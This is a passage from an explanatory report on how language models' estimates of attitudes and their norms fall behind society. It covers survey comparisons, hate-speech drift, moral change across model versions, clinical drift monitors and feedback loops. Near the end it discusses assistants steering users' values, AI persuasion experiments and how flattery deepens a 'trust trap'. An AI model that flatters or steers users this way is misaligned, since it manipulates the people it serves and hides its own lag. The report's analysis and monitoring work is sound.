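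Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt changed each model's average error by less than 0.01 units. This was a weak test, since models should already describe the present when a question gives no year. But it suggests that users can't remove the lag just by adding a date.

### The same question in two different years

A map that combines many questions can hide changes that cancel each other out. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines questions one at a time. It uses 10,360 pairs of results from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, covering 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. Each pair shows how one country answered the same question in an earlier and a later year. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3, estimated the full spread of answers for both years.

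The survey question on whether army rule is a good or bad way to govern the country, as answered by people in Bangladesh, shows why the full spread of answers matters. The running totals in this table add up the answers from the top.

| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | Running total, 1996 | Running total, 2018 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% | 1.0% | 13.1% | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% | 6.8% | 39.0% | 32.2 |
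| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% | 29.9% | 61.2% | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The share of respondents who called army rule good rose from about 7% to 39%, but "very bad" was the most common answer in both years. A test that scored only the most common answer would therefore show no change. The most common answer stayed the same in 68% of all the pairs in which attitudes shifted.

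Saha and colleagues instead measured change with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how many people moved and how far along the scale:

distance = sum of the differences between running totals / (number of answers − 1)

For Bangladesh, this is (0.121 + 0.322 + 0.313) / 3, or about 0.25. A distance of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means everyone moved from one end of the scale to the other. The researchers called a distance of 0.20 or more a very strong shift.

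To avoid testing models on countries or topics they knew little about, the researchers kept the three-quarters of questions on which each model's undated answers came closest to at least one survey. Among pairs with a distance above 0.03, both of a model's predictions were closer to the same year's responses in 80% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. Each prediction was closer to its own year's responses in only 9% to 15%. When both predictions were closer to the same year, it was the later year slightly more often than the earlier one, so the models were not simply reproducing older attitudes.

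DeepSeek-V3 gave exactly the same prediction for both years in 56% of the pairs with a moderate shift, and GPT-5.4 did so in 16%. When the predictions differed, they captured a median of only 26% to 40% of the very strong shifts.

The models did best on family life. When attitudes to it had shifted strongly, their predictions moved in the right direction 94% of the time, compared with about half the time for democracy and social inequality. Perhaps the training text describes attitudes to family life becoming more liberal more often than it describes growing support for army rule.

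The models' accuracy also differed by region on World Values Survey questions where attitudes had shifted strongly. They were accurate for both years in 35% of pairs from Western countries and 16% from the Middle East and North Africa. Where attitudes had stayed stable, the figures were 71% and 72%. A check using only stable attitudes would therefore have missed the regional difference.

When the prompt gave no year, the models' answers were closest to the newest survey in 46% to 48% of cases. This does not necessarily show a lag, because many questions had three or more surveys, and a random choice among them would often pick an earlier one. Saha and colleagues found that where only two surveys existed, Llama-3.3-70B's answers were closer to the newer one 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With three or more surveys, its answers were closest to the newest 36% of the time, compared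 with 31% by chance. Both rates are close to chance, so many answers to undated prompts may not reflect any particular period.

Naming a year made predictions worse about as often as it made them better. The exception was very strong shifts, where naming the earlier year slightly improved every model's average accuracy. Naming the later year made little difference.

### Why the newest survey can still fit best

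Liu and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they compared models with the last three rounds of the World Values Survey on 75 questions. The answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were closest to the latest round. They suggest this is because the people whose feedback shapes a model hold present-day views, and because the internet has more text from recent years.

Their method differed in ways that may have favoured the latest round. The researchers did not name a country in the prompt. For each model, they used the latest round to select countries, keeping only those whose opinions the model matched about as well as the worldwide average did.

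They also averaged their results across countries, which probably explains much of the apparent conflict. For example, a model's answers for three countries might lie 0.10, 0.16 and 0.16 units from the latest survey, and 0.30, 0.14 and 0.14 from the previous one. The latest survey fits better on average (0.14 against 0.19), but the previous one fits better in two of the three countries. Daryani and colleagues found this pattern in their own data, where all four models fitted the latest survey best on average, but for Claude and GPT it was the closest survey in fewer than half the countries. A model's answers can therefore be closest to current attitudes on average but closer to older ones in many individual countries.

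### Describing an attitude and acting on it

All three studies tested models' estimates of what people believe, not the advice the models give. In a country where most adults disapprove of divorce, a model that overestimates the disapproval by 20 percentage points could give a user exactly the same help filing for divorce as a model that reports it correctly. The studies therefore don't show that the models' advice is outdated, even if one thinks it should match current opinion.

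Sometimes, though, good advice depends on what other people think. If someone asks whether a joke would offend their colleagues in Seoul, the model has to estimate local attitudes. An outdated estimate can produce bad advice even when the model's norm of avoiding needless offence is sound. A judge who consults a model about what ordinary people consider reasonable faces the same risk.

Access to current information may not correct such estimates. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) examines predictions that models made almost daily during the 2024 American presidential campaign. All nine model set-ups overestimated how favourably voters saw Kamala Harris, by 10% to 40% relative to the polls. Models with internet access were not consistently more accurate, so old data alone is unlikely to explain the errors.

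### Judging hate speech as words change

Deciding whether a post is hateful is closer to acting on a norm, because a website may delete the post as a result. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on this task, using Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The meaning of a word can change a great deal in that time. "Gammon", for example, means ham but also became a political insult.

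Most of the models were worse at detecting hateful posts from later in the period, but better at recognising harmless ones. GPT-4o, the best of them, had an F1 score of 76 out of 100 on hateful posts from 2017 and 60 on those from 2022.

Much of this decline may come from hateful posts becoming rarer rather than from changes in language. FLAN-T5-small apparently never labelled a post hateful, and its scores on harmless posts imply that the hateful share fell from about 50% to about 30%. F1 usually falls when hateful posts become rarer, because false alarms then make up more of the posts a model flags. If GPT-4o had recognised each kind of post as well in 2022 as in 2017, its score would still have dropped to about 63, which leaves only about three points for new words, new norms and everything else. The models with known cutoffs also had training data from 2021 or later, so most of the posts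 were written before those cutoffs.

A second experiment, by Di Bonaventura and colleagues, avoids the problem by replacing one word in each of 341 sentences with a newer expression that means the same. The correct verdict should therefore not have changed. Six of the 20 models changed their verdict in more than 10% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 9.4%. New vocabulary can evidently affect how a model applies a norm. But the experiment kept the meaning of each sentence fixed, so it could not show whether a model's standard of what is hateful had become outdated.

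Standard hate-speech tests would not have reliably identified the models that handled change best. The models' rankings on four such tests correlated weakly and negatively with their rankings on the yearly posts (−0.15 to −0.28), and all four estimates were compatible with no correlation.

### Moral answers from one version to the next

Researchers could measure the lag directly by asking successive versions of a model for moral advice and comparing the answers with surveys from the same years. No published study appears to have done this, but several have measured how moral or political answers differ between versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites work by Naser that traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models.

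ChatGPT's political answers have also changed. *“Turning right”?* compared several versions using more than 3,000 tests and found that newer ones were still on the libertarian left but had shifted significantly to the right. The study could not link the shift directly to changes in the training data.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that the values expressed by GPT, Qwen and Llama models became more uniform over successive generations. The training that turns a base model into an assistant also shifted those values, in different directions for different models. Such shifts do not necessarily reflect changes in public opinion.

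Newer models may even move away from human judgement. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger and more capable models from every major provider differed more from a human baseline on moral dilemmas. The author calls this finding preliminary because the samples of questions and answers were small. If the finding holds up, replacing an old model with a new one would not reliably bring the moral advice users get closer to current attitudes.

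A model's answers can also change while its name stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured several components of how models answer yes-or-no moral questions. In one model, one component halved within seven weeks while another barely changed, and the study could not identify the cause. Kaplan reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a name that OpenAI can reassign to an updated version. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the tests. Anyone measuring how a fixed model falls behind society should therefore use one whose weights they can download and keep.

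## Detecting drift after deployment

The studies of medical advice and social attitudes tested models once or twice. A hospital or company that relies on a model for years needs to check it routinely. The check should raise an alarm soon after the model becomes outdated, without so many false alarms that staff ignore it. Factories have long had the same problem with machines that slowly go out of adjustment, and most clinical methods for detecting drift borrow from factory quality control.

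### Control charts and running totals

A control chart plots a number over time, such as deaths per month, between limits that the number should rarely cross unless something has changed. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends such charts for clinical AI, partly because hospitals already use them to monitor other kinds of care. Even a well-calibrated model has good and bad months by chance. The limits help staff distinguish this ordinary variation from changes with a particular cause, such as a new treatment guideline.

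The imaginary hospital described earlier shows how much the length of each period matters. Its model predicts 80 deaths a year, or 6.67 a month. The limits are commonly set three standard deviations either side of the expected number. For one month that gives limits of about −0.5 and 14 deaths, so even a month with no deaths would not raise an alarm. For a year the limits are 55 and 105, so a fall to 40 deaths would raise an alarm, but only at the end of the year.

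A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, usually detects small, lasting changes sooner because it adds up the evidence from successive periods. To look for a fall in deaths, the hospital updates a running total every month:

new total = max(0, old total + expected deaths − K − actual deaths)

K is half the smallest change that the hospital wants to detect quickly. To detect a halving of deaths, from 6.67 to 3.33 a month, K is 1.67, so each month adds 5 minus that month's deaths to the total. While the model's predictions are right, most months lower the total, and it stays near zero. In this example, the death rate halves after the third month, and the hospital has set the alarm for any total above 8.

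| Month | Deaths | 5 − deaths | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 9 | 2 | 3 | 11 |

The alarm comes in the sixth month after the change, although no single month was unusual. A lower limit would give earlier alarms but more false ones. Statisticians usually choose the limit by deciding how long, on average, the chart should run before a false alarm. Feng and colleagues simulated a system that predicts dangerously low blood pressure. In the simulation, conditions changed at the 30th patient, and the chart raised an alarm at the 35th.

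Counting deaths can miss errors that cancel out, such as predictions that are too high for some patients and too low for others. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) introduces a CUSUM that tracks calibration directly. It compares the probability the model gave each outcome with the probability that outcome would have had if the model were wrong in a specified way.

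For instance, the hospital might suspect that patients' true odds of death are half what the model predicts. A predicted risk of 20% would then mean a real risk of 11.1%. The total rises by ln(0.889/0.8), or 0.11, if the patient survives and falls by 0.59 if the patient dies.

This chart needs only predictions and outcomes, so a hospital can use it on a commercial product without knowing how the product works. However, the model must be well calibrated when monitoring begins. Franck and colleagues first had to correct their example model, a neural network that distinguishes pictures of vehicles from those of animals. Under their correction formula, a 99% score for "vehicle" corresponded to a real probability of about 66%.

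### A calibration curve that updates itself

In 2020 Davis and colleagues, who had compared how kidney models age, described a drift detector that also collects the data needed to correct the model. It keeps a curve of observed against predicted risk and updates it as new outcomes arrive. The updates use online stochastic gradient descent, which moves the curve slightly in the direction that would have reduced its error on the latest data. At each level of predicted risk, the distance between the curve and the model's prediction estimates how wrong the model currently is for those patients.

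The detector then looks for a rise in this error over a window of recent patients, adjusting the window's length to the data. *Driftage* describes a well-known method of this type, ADWIN, which splits the window into an older and a newer part and compares their averages. If the average error were 1 percentage point in the older part and 4 in the newer part, and chance could not explain the difference, ADWIN would report drift and discard the older part. While the averages remain similar, the window can keep growing.

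When Davis and colleagues' system raises an alarm, it also returns a window of recent data that may be suitable for updating the model. The system detected drift accurately in simulations and case studies, and in the simulations the windows contained mostly data from after the drift began. Davis and colleagues designed it for models built with many kinds of learning algorithm, although Franck and colleagues describe it as limited to logistic regression.

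Researchers in New York used a simpler version during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, they checked calibration on a window of 2,000 patients, moved the window forward 500 patients at a time, and updated their models whenever the error passed a threshold. The updated models always did better than the originals. A window of 2,000 patients suits a large city in an epidemic better than a small hospital, where it might cover several years and mix old conditions with new ones.

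### The cost of checking every day

Checking a model more often creates more false alarms. If a hospital tests a stable model for drift every day at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect 365 × 0.05, or about 18, false alarms a year. If each day's test uses new patients, the chance of a year with no false alarms is 0.95^365, less than one in a hundred million.

The traditional remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A daily test would then raise an alarm only if its result had less than a 0.014% probability under stable conditions. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* examined five common detectors that compare incoming data with a reference set, and found that the correction reduced false alarms but often made the detectors miss real changes. The correction also requires the hospital to decide in advance how many tests it will run, which is awkward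 for a model with no planned retirement date.

An anytime-valid test avoids the problem by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the monitor. The test tracks the total held by an imaginary gambler who starts with one coin and bets, at fair odds, that something has changed. If nothing has changed, Ville's inequality guarantees that the gambler has no more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 coins, however long the game lasts. To limit the false-alarm probability to α, the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches 1/α, which is 20 coins for α = 0.05. The hospital can check the total every day, or after every patient, without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

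*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) applies this idea to calibration with a method called PITMonitor. For each outcome, PITMonitor first calculates the probability the model had given to a value at or below it. For example, if a model predicts a blood pressure of 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and the reading is 90, the result is 0.84. PITMonitor then ranks this number among all the earlier ones. As long as the model's errors keep the same pattern, a new number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking.

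The bet is that new numbers will land where recent ones have been landing. Farran divided the ranking into 100 parts, but this example uses four for simplicity. If 40% of past numbers landed in the top quarter and 20% in each of the others, the next number multiplies the stake by 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 if it lands in the top quarter, and by 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 if it lands elsewhere. When all quarters are equally likely, the average multiplier is (1.6 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8)/4 = 1, so the bet is fair. If 40% of new numbers do land in the top quarter, a stake of one coin will typically reach 20 coins after about 55 observations.

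Nobody knows in advance when a change will begin, so PITMonitor spreads its bet of one coin over time. At observation *t*, it adds a new share of 1/(t(t + 1)) to the stake before multiplying. The shares add up to one coin over an unlimited time, which preserves the guarantee. Because the shares shrink, a change that begins late needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm.

Farran compared PITMonitor with seven existing detectors on 10,000 artificial data streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after it. The change was sudden, gradual, or local. A local change began with some kinds of input and spread to others in stages. This table shows three of the detectors, whose false-alarm and detection rates were the same for all three kinds of change.

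| Detector | False alarms | Changes detected | Mean delay, sudden | Mean delay, gradual | Mean delay, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| Page-Hinkley | 99.6% | 0.4% | 1 | 6 | 70 |

Each detector stopped at its first alarm, and PITMonitor's detection and false alarm rates add up to 100%, so it seems to have missed a change only when it had already raised a false alarm. But it took an average of 1,919 observations to detect local drift, which is over three-quarters of the data that followed the change.

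ADWIN did better on every measure in this test. But its guarantee covers only one window at a time, so false alarms would accumulate if it ran for much longer. Page-Hinkley is a form of CUSUM, so its performance depends on the limit the user sets. Its near-total failure probably reflects the software's default settings, which Farran left unchanged for all the older detectors.

PITMonitor raises an alarm when a model's calibration changes. A model that was wrong from the start and stays equally wrong should not trigger it, just as the definition of an outdated norm excludes norms that were always wrong. However, PITMonitor can't distinguish improvement from deterioration, and it reacts more slowly to a change that follows a long stable period.

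### When outcomes come late or never

These detectors need outcomes, so nobody can use them to check a prediction of 30-day survival until 30 days have passed. Feng and colleagues suggest also monitoring how well the model predicts an earlier outcome, such as survival to five days. This substitute doesn't have to be as reliable as one in a drug trial, because a false alarm leads only to an investigation. Some outcomes never appear, for instance when a doctor acts on a warning and prevents the predicted event.

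Hospitals can also monitor the model's inputs, such as patients' ages and blood pressures, which are available immediately. This would reveal a new scanner or an influx of older patients. But detecting such a change would not show whether the predictions had become worse. Feng and colleagues give a similar warning about charts of how much weight a model gives each input. A blood test may seem to become more important because patients' results have moved into a range that the model weights heavily, even though the test has become less informative.

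Monitoring inputs can also miss real drift, because the right answer for the same patient can change. This weakness is more serious for norms. A website could detect a new slang word by tracking the vocabulary of its users' posts. But if people's opinion of the same posts changed, neither the inputs nor the answers of a moderation model with fixed weights would change. The website would need new human judgements, or a new edition of a written standard, to discover that the model's norm was outdated.

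### What hospitals do in practice

Few records of routine monitoring have been published. One is *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023), which followed a model in Amsterdam that predicts whether a blood culture will find bacteria. The model is meant to spare low-risk patients the test. It ran in the background of the hospital's record system for a year from October 2021 and made predictions for 3,035 emergency visits. Doctors could not see the predictions, so the model did not affect their decisions.

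The researchers charted the model's performance every month. The average AUC was 0.78, similar to earlier tests, and no month crossed the limits. The share of patients admitted to hospital did cross them, falling as COVID-19 rules and treatment changed. With an alarm based on admissions, staff would have looked for a fault that the performance charts did not show.

Schinkel and colleagues conclude that the model needed no recalibration, but their charts could have missed a moderate problem because each month had only about 250 visits, around 34 of them with a positive culture. The monthly AUC varied between 0.68 and 0.86 without raising an alarm. If positive cultures had fallen by a fifth, about the size of the drift that Kolla and colleagues found in the veterans' risk score, the monthly count would have dropped to about 27, still within three-standard-deviation limits of roughly 18 and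 50.

Schinkel and colleagues also did not chart calibration directly. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting a positive culture as 1 and a negative one as 0. The score averaged 0.10, which they took as a sign of good calibration. But the Brier score also reflects how well a model ranks patients, and a model that gave every patient the average risk of 13.4% would have scored about 0.12.

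Most radiology departments probably do less than this. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States in 2024. The most common method was to manually compare the AI's results on past cases with the radiologists' reports. Automated and statistical methods were much less common, and most of the AI projects were not yet in full clinical use. The radiologists' main difficulties were a lack of staff time and money, and uncertainty about how to monitor so many different products.

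Chow and colleagues had looked for radiologists with experience of AI or an interest in it, so ordinary departments may monitor even less. They cite a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's diagnoses with the radiologist's. Comparing the AI's output with the report is also limited because the radiologist may be wrong, but it is still a reasonable way to begin. The radiologists recommended starting with simple periodic comparisons and checking more often where errors could do more harm.

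### Building a monitor for norms

An auditor could adapt these methods to a language model's norms by asking a fixed version of the model the same questions and checking its answers against a standard that can change. The auditor might write 100 test cases, such as a post containing a reclaimed word or a question about a newborn's vaccines, and keep them private so that developers can't train a model to pass them. At the start, the auditor would run each case several times and save the model's typical answer.

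If written guidance covers a case, the auditor records the document, its date and its recommendation. Feng and colleagues advise hospital staff to follow announcements of policy changes instead of waiting for the effects to show up on a chart, and the auditor can likewise follow announcements from medical societies and courts. When a recommendation changes, the auditor grades the saved answer against the new edition. If the answer met the old edition but fails the new one, the monitor raises an alarm. This part of the monitor needs no statistics about the public. For the federal advice on hepatitis B, it would have raised an alarm in late 2025 and withdrawn the alarm in March 2026.

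Other cases need human judges, so in each wave, perhaps once every three months, the auditor recruits a new random panel from the population whose judgement is supposed to count. They read the case and the saved answer and say whether the answer is acceptable. Since the answer is the same every time, a real fall in agreement must come from a change in the people judging it.

The size of the panel depends on the smallest change worth detecting. If 60% of the first panel accepts an answer, and the auditor wants to notice a fall to 50%, the standard formula is:

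people per wave = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. Detecting a fall to 55% would take about 1,530 people per wave, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample.

One panel can judge many cases, but each additional case adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 cases and no change in attitudes, the auditor should expect an average of one false alarm in every wave after the first. A Bonferroni correction for the 20 cases would raise the number of people needed from 385 to about 730, and would still not account for testing in multiple waves.

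An anytime-valid rule suits this job better. The auditor first sets a minimum, such as 60% agreement, and starts each case with a stake of 1. The auditor then multiplies the stake by 1.25 (0.5/0.4) for every panel member who rejects the answer and by 0.83 (0.5/0.6) for every member who accepts it. The average multiplier is 1 if agreement is exactly 60% and below 1 if agreement is higher. If agreement has fallen to 50%, the stake will typically pass 20 after about 150 people. With this rule, the auditor could question a few people every week instead of waiting for the next large panel.

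The figure of 150 is lower than 385 mainly because the auditor chose the minimum instead of estimating it from an earlier panel. If the 60% were an estimate from 385 people, the true figure could easily be 57%, and the guarantee against false alarms would not hold. With 20 cases, the auditor would also need to raise the threshold, for example from 20 to 400, to keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5%.

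An alarm should lead to an investigation, not an automatic update. The auditor would check whether the recruitment method had changed, whether a recent news story had temporarily affected opinion, and whether a second panel gave the same result.

### What the monitor would miss

A fixed list of cases makes the waves comparable, but it covers only topics that someone thought of at the start. A list written in 2019 would not have included going to work with a cough during a pandemic. The auditor can add cases from recent conversations and users' complaints, while keeping the old ones for comparison. Some of the radiologists' departments also relied on users to report errors, but found it hard to get busy people to report them consistently.

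Averaging can hide drift even on a listed topic. If agreement on one case out of 100 falls from 60% to 20%, the average across all cases falls by only 0.4 percentage points. Farran's results for local drift suggest that a monitor of the whole stream may detect such a change very late, so the auditor should chart each case separately, even though this requires larger panels.

An overall figure can hide a change within one group of people. If agreement starts at 60% in both halves of a population, then rises to 70% in one half and falls to 50% in the other, the total stays at 60%. Clinical monitoring has this weakness too. *Emerging algorithmic bias*, a study of models that predict complications after surgery, describes current practice as maintaining one model for all patients.

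Drift is harder to detect in the views of smaller groups. If the people a slur targets are 10% of the public, a panel of 385 will include about 39 of them, far too few to detect a fall from 60% to 50%. A general panel would need about 3,850 members to include enough of them. Recruiting a separate panel from the group would be cheaper, and the group's judgement may be the standard for a reclaimed word anyway.

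The auditor could also mistake ordinary disagreement for drift. If 60% of people accept an answer, the other 40% may have rejected it for decades, so their objection does not show that the norm is outdated. Two random panels of 385 people from a population whose views have not changed will still differ by more than five percentage points about one time in six. The difference will be larger if the first panel contains more students and the second more pensioners. The auditor can reduce this risk by recruiting in the same way each time and asking some of the original members to judge the same cases again. If their views have not changed but the new panel's views are different, the auditor should first suspect a difference in recruitment, though younger people with different attitudes may also have joined the population.

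## When a model changes the standard it is checked against

A deployed model can change the reference standard it is checked against, although methods for detecting drift usually assume that it doesn't. For example, a clinical warning that works prevents the outcome it predicted, and a popular chatbot may influence the opinions that an auditor's panel later reports.

### Accurate warnings that look wrong

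Suppose a model correctly predicts that each of 100 patients has a 30% risk of septic shock without treatment. Doctors treat them all, which halves the risk, and 15 patients go into shock. The observed-to-expected ratio is 15/30 = 0.5, so a simple monitor would flag the model as overpredicting even though its predictions were correct.

If the hospital recalibrates the model to match these outcomes, the next 100 similar patients will get a predicted risk of 15%. If the doctors treat only patients whose risk is above 20%, they will now withhold the treatment that worked, and 30 patients will go into shock.

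| Round | Predicted risk | Do doctors treat? | Events per 100 patients | Monitor's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Yes | 15 | Model overpredicts |
| 2, after recalibration | 15% | No | 30 | Model underpredicts |
| 3, after another recalibration | 30% | Yes | 15 | Model overpredicts |

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh pointed out in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019) that the better a model and its treatments work, the faster the model will seem to deteriorate. TREWS, an American early warning system for sepsis, is a likely example of this. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which TREWS reduced hospital deaths and led doctors to order antibiotics sooner.

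Retraining on the new outcomes can also make a model worse at distinguishing patients who will die from those who will survive. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a 2023 simulation of this by Vaid and colleagues, which used 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston. They set a model to catch 90% of deaths, then measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged. HealthDay reports that specificity fell by 9% to 39% after a single retraining. Using one model can also distort the data used to train another. When the researchers built a mortality model after a kidney injury model was already in use, the mortality model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower.

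Acting on a prediction can also make a wrong model look right. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant a 9% chance. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, as do similar patients, and a model retrained on these deaths predicts a 0% chance. If ECMO improves and could now save such patients, the records won't show it, and a calibration chart will show no problem because these patients keep dying as predicted.

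### Estimating the risk without treatment

Lenert and colleagues recommended building treatments into the model along with the outcome. In a reply, *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims* (2019), Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues agreed about the problem but argued that including treatments was not enough. If doctors have always treated patients with a certain warning sign, the records will show those patients doing well, and an ordinary model may learn that the sign is harmless. Sperrin and colleagues want the model to estimate a patient's risk if nobody intervenes. For the 100 patients above, that risk is 30% both before and after doctors start to use the model.

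Prediction under intervention means estimating outcomes under a chosen treatment, or under none. Balcarcel and colleagues note that such methods work best with data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, statisticians must assume they have measured everything that affected both the doctors' choice of treatment and the patients' outcomes.

A model used at repeated visits can count a treatment's benefit twice. Suppose a patient has a 20% risk of heart disease, and a drug would cut it to 15% by lowering blood pressure from 140 to 130. At the next visit, a model that lowers its estimate both for the drug and for the lower reading reports a risk of about 11%. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, avoid this by continuing to enter 140, the last reading before treatment. They tested the approach on records of 4 million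 people in Britain. It gave consistent estimates from one visit to the next and ranked patients by risk as accurately as before, but it assumes that blood pressure would have stayed at 140 without the drug.

For monitoring, Feng and colleagues consider a simpler option, which is to check the model only on patients whom doctors did not treat. These patients mostly have low predicted risks, so overall measures such as the AUC would be misleading. But the monitor can still compare patients who have the same predicted risk, if one of two assumptions holds:

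- **No hidden selection.** Among patients with the same prediction, and the same values of any other recorded factors the monitor takes into account, the choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would have had the event without treatment.
- **Constant selection.** Doctors may treat the frailer patients, but the resulting difference stays the same over time. If untreated patients with a 30% prediction have always had the event 24% of the time, a fall to 18% suggests that the true risk for all such patients has fallen from 30% to 24%.

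Feng and colleagues tried the method on the records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. The method raised an alarm in late 2020, and its chart had begun to climb in May. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the anaesthetists had changed how they gave anti-sickness drugs. The researchers counted patients as untreated if they had received fewer than two such drugs, so a change in the use of a single drug could have contributed to the alarm.

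The method works poorly when doctors trust the model too much. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. If the true risk had changed most for high-risk patients, the monitor took much longer to detect the change, because few of those patients remained untreated. In the example of the 100 patients, doctors treated everyone, so the monitor would have no data.

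A hospital could then withhold the model's recommendations for a random sample of patients, where ethical. Balcarcel and colleagues also suggest randomly assigning whole units or hospitals to use the model or not. Such a trial measures whether the model helps patients, but it can take years, and the model may be out of date by the end. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that a hospital must first define what it wants to monitor in causal terms, because this determines whether ordinary records are enough or it needs an experiment.

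### A personal assistant and a changing society

A chatbot could change the standard it is checked against by changing people's minds. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, cites several experiments on AI persuasion. In one, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4% of the time when it had basic information about its opponent. In another, short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

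Tomašev and colleagues built a mathematical model of what might happen if everyone had a personal AI assistant that adapted to them. It represents three things as points in a space of values: the user's values, the assistant's record of those values, and the "environment", meaning the values that would currently serve the user best in society. Without the influence of other people and random variation, the rules for each step are:

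change in user's values = α × (record − user) + w × (environment − user)

change in record = λ × (user − record)

Under the first rule, the assistant pulls the user towards its record with strength α, and experience of the world pulls the user towards the environment with strength w. Under the second, the record moves towards the user at rate λ. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but a higher α means more influence over the user, which is not necessarily better alignment. The default values are α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05.

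Now let the environment move in one direction by a distance v at every step. Eventually the user and the record also move by v per step, and the gaps between all three stay constant. The sizes of the gaps follow from the two rules:

1. The record moves by v only if λ × (user − record) = v. It therefore trails the user by v/λ = 10v.
2. The assistant pulls the user back by α × 10v = v at each step. To move forward by v anyway, the user has to gain 2v from experience.
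3. Experience provides w × (environment − user), so this gap must be 2v/0.05 = 40v.

The user is therefore 40 steps behind the environment, and the record is 50 steps behind. Without the assistant's influence, the user would be 20 steps behind. In general, the user's lag is (α + λ)/(λw) steps, and the record's lag is 1/λ steps longer. The table shows how much the result depends on the settings.

| Setting | User's lag (steps) | Record's lag (steps) |
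|---|---|---|
| No influence (α = 0) | 20 | 30 |
| Weak influence (α = 0.01) | 22 | 32 |
| Default values | 40 | 50 |
| Strong influence (α = 0.5) | 120 | 130 |
| Default influence, faster record (λ = 0.5) | 24 | 26 |

A step in the model has no fixed length, so 40 steps could mean months or decades. Tomašev and colleagues did not estimate the default values from data. By default, the assistant's pull on the user is twice as strong as that of everything the user learns from the world directly. If the assistant's pull were a tenth as strong, the user's lag would be only two steps longer than with no assistant.

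An assistant whose values never changed would have a λ of 0. With the other settings at their defaults, its user would move only a third as fast as the environment, and the gap would keep growing until someone updated the assistant. This case is closest to a deployed model with fixed weights and no memory of its users.

### The trust trap

In the model, people use their assistant more when it agrees with them:

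probability of use = exp(−γ × (user − record)²)

When the environment moves by 0.002 per step, the record is 0.02 from the user. At the default γ of 5, the probability of use is therefore 99.8%, although the user is 0.08 from the environment. Raising α to 0.5 triples the user's distance from the environment to 0.24. But the gap between user and record depends only on v and λ, so the probability of use stays at 99.8%.

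Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. The user and the assistant agree with each other while both fall behind, so nothing prompts the user to stop relying on it. In one simulation, the environment underwent a large, sudden change. Users whose assistants had little influence on them soon adapted, while those whose assistants had a strong influence stayed far behind and kept using them. Flattery would make the trap harder to escape, because users would be slower to notice that the record no longer matched their values.

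A company that judged its assistant by usage or user satisfaction would miss the problem. But the trap depends on the assumption that agreement with users' views alone determines whether they use the assistant. Someone might stop using an assistant whose advice kept turning out badly at work, however well it matched their views.

The environment may also respond to the users. Laws and customs partly follow what people think, so if assistants hold people back, institutions may change more slowly too. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation and give a formula for the environment's speed:

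speed = v / (1 + (κ/w) × (1 + α/λ))

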